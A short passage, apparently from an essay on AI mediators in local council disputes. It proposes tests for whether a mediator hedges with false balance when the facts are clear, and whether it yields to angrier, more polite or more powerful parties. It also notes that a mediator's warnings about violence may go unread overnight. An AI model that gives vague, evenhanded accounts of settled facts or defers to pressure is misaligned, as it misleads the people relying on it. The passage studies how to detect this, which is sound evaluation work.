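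Researchers could test for this problem by giving an AI mediator the same argument about the consultation twice, once with minutes showing that the council chose the site beforehand and once with minutes showing that it chose the site afterwards. If the AI writes "There are different views on the timing" both times, it is treating a false claim as equal to a true one. A test that only swaps the two sides' names can't detect this, because an AI that is equally vague about everyone would pass. Researchers could also make the side that is wrong angrier, more polite or more powerful, and see whether the AI becomes less willing to say when the council chose the site.

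Detecting a problem also helps only if somebody can act on it. A human mediator who stops a session can call a lawyer, a refuge or the police. A council that buys an AI mediator to avoid paying for a human one may have nobody on duty to read its warnings, so a warning about violence sent at eleven at night might go unread until morning.
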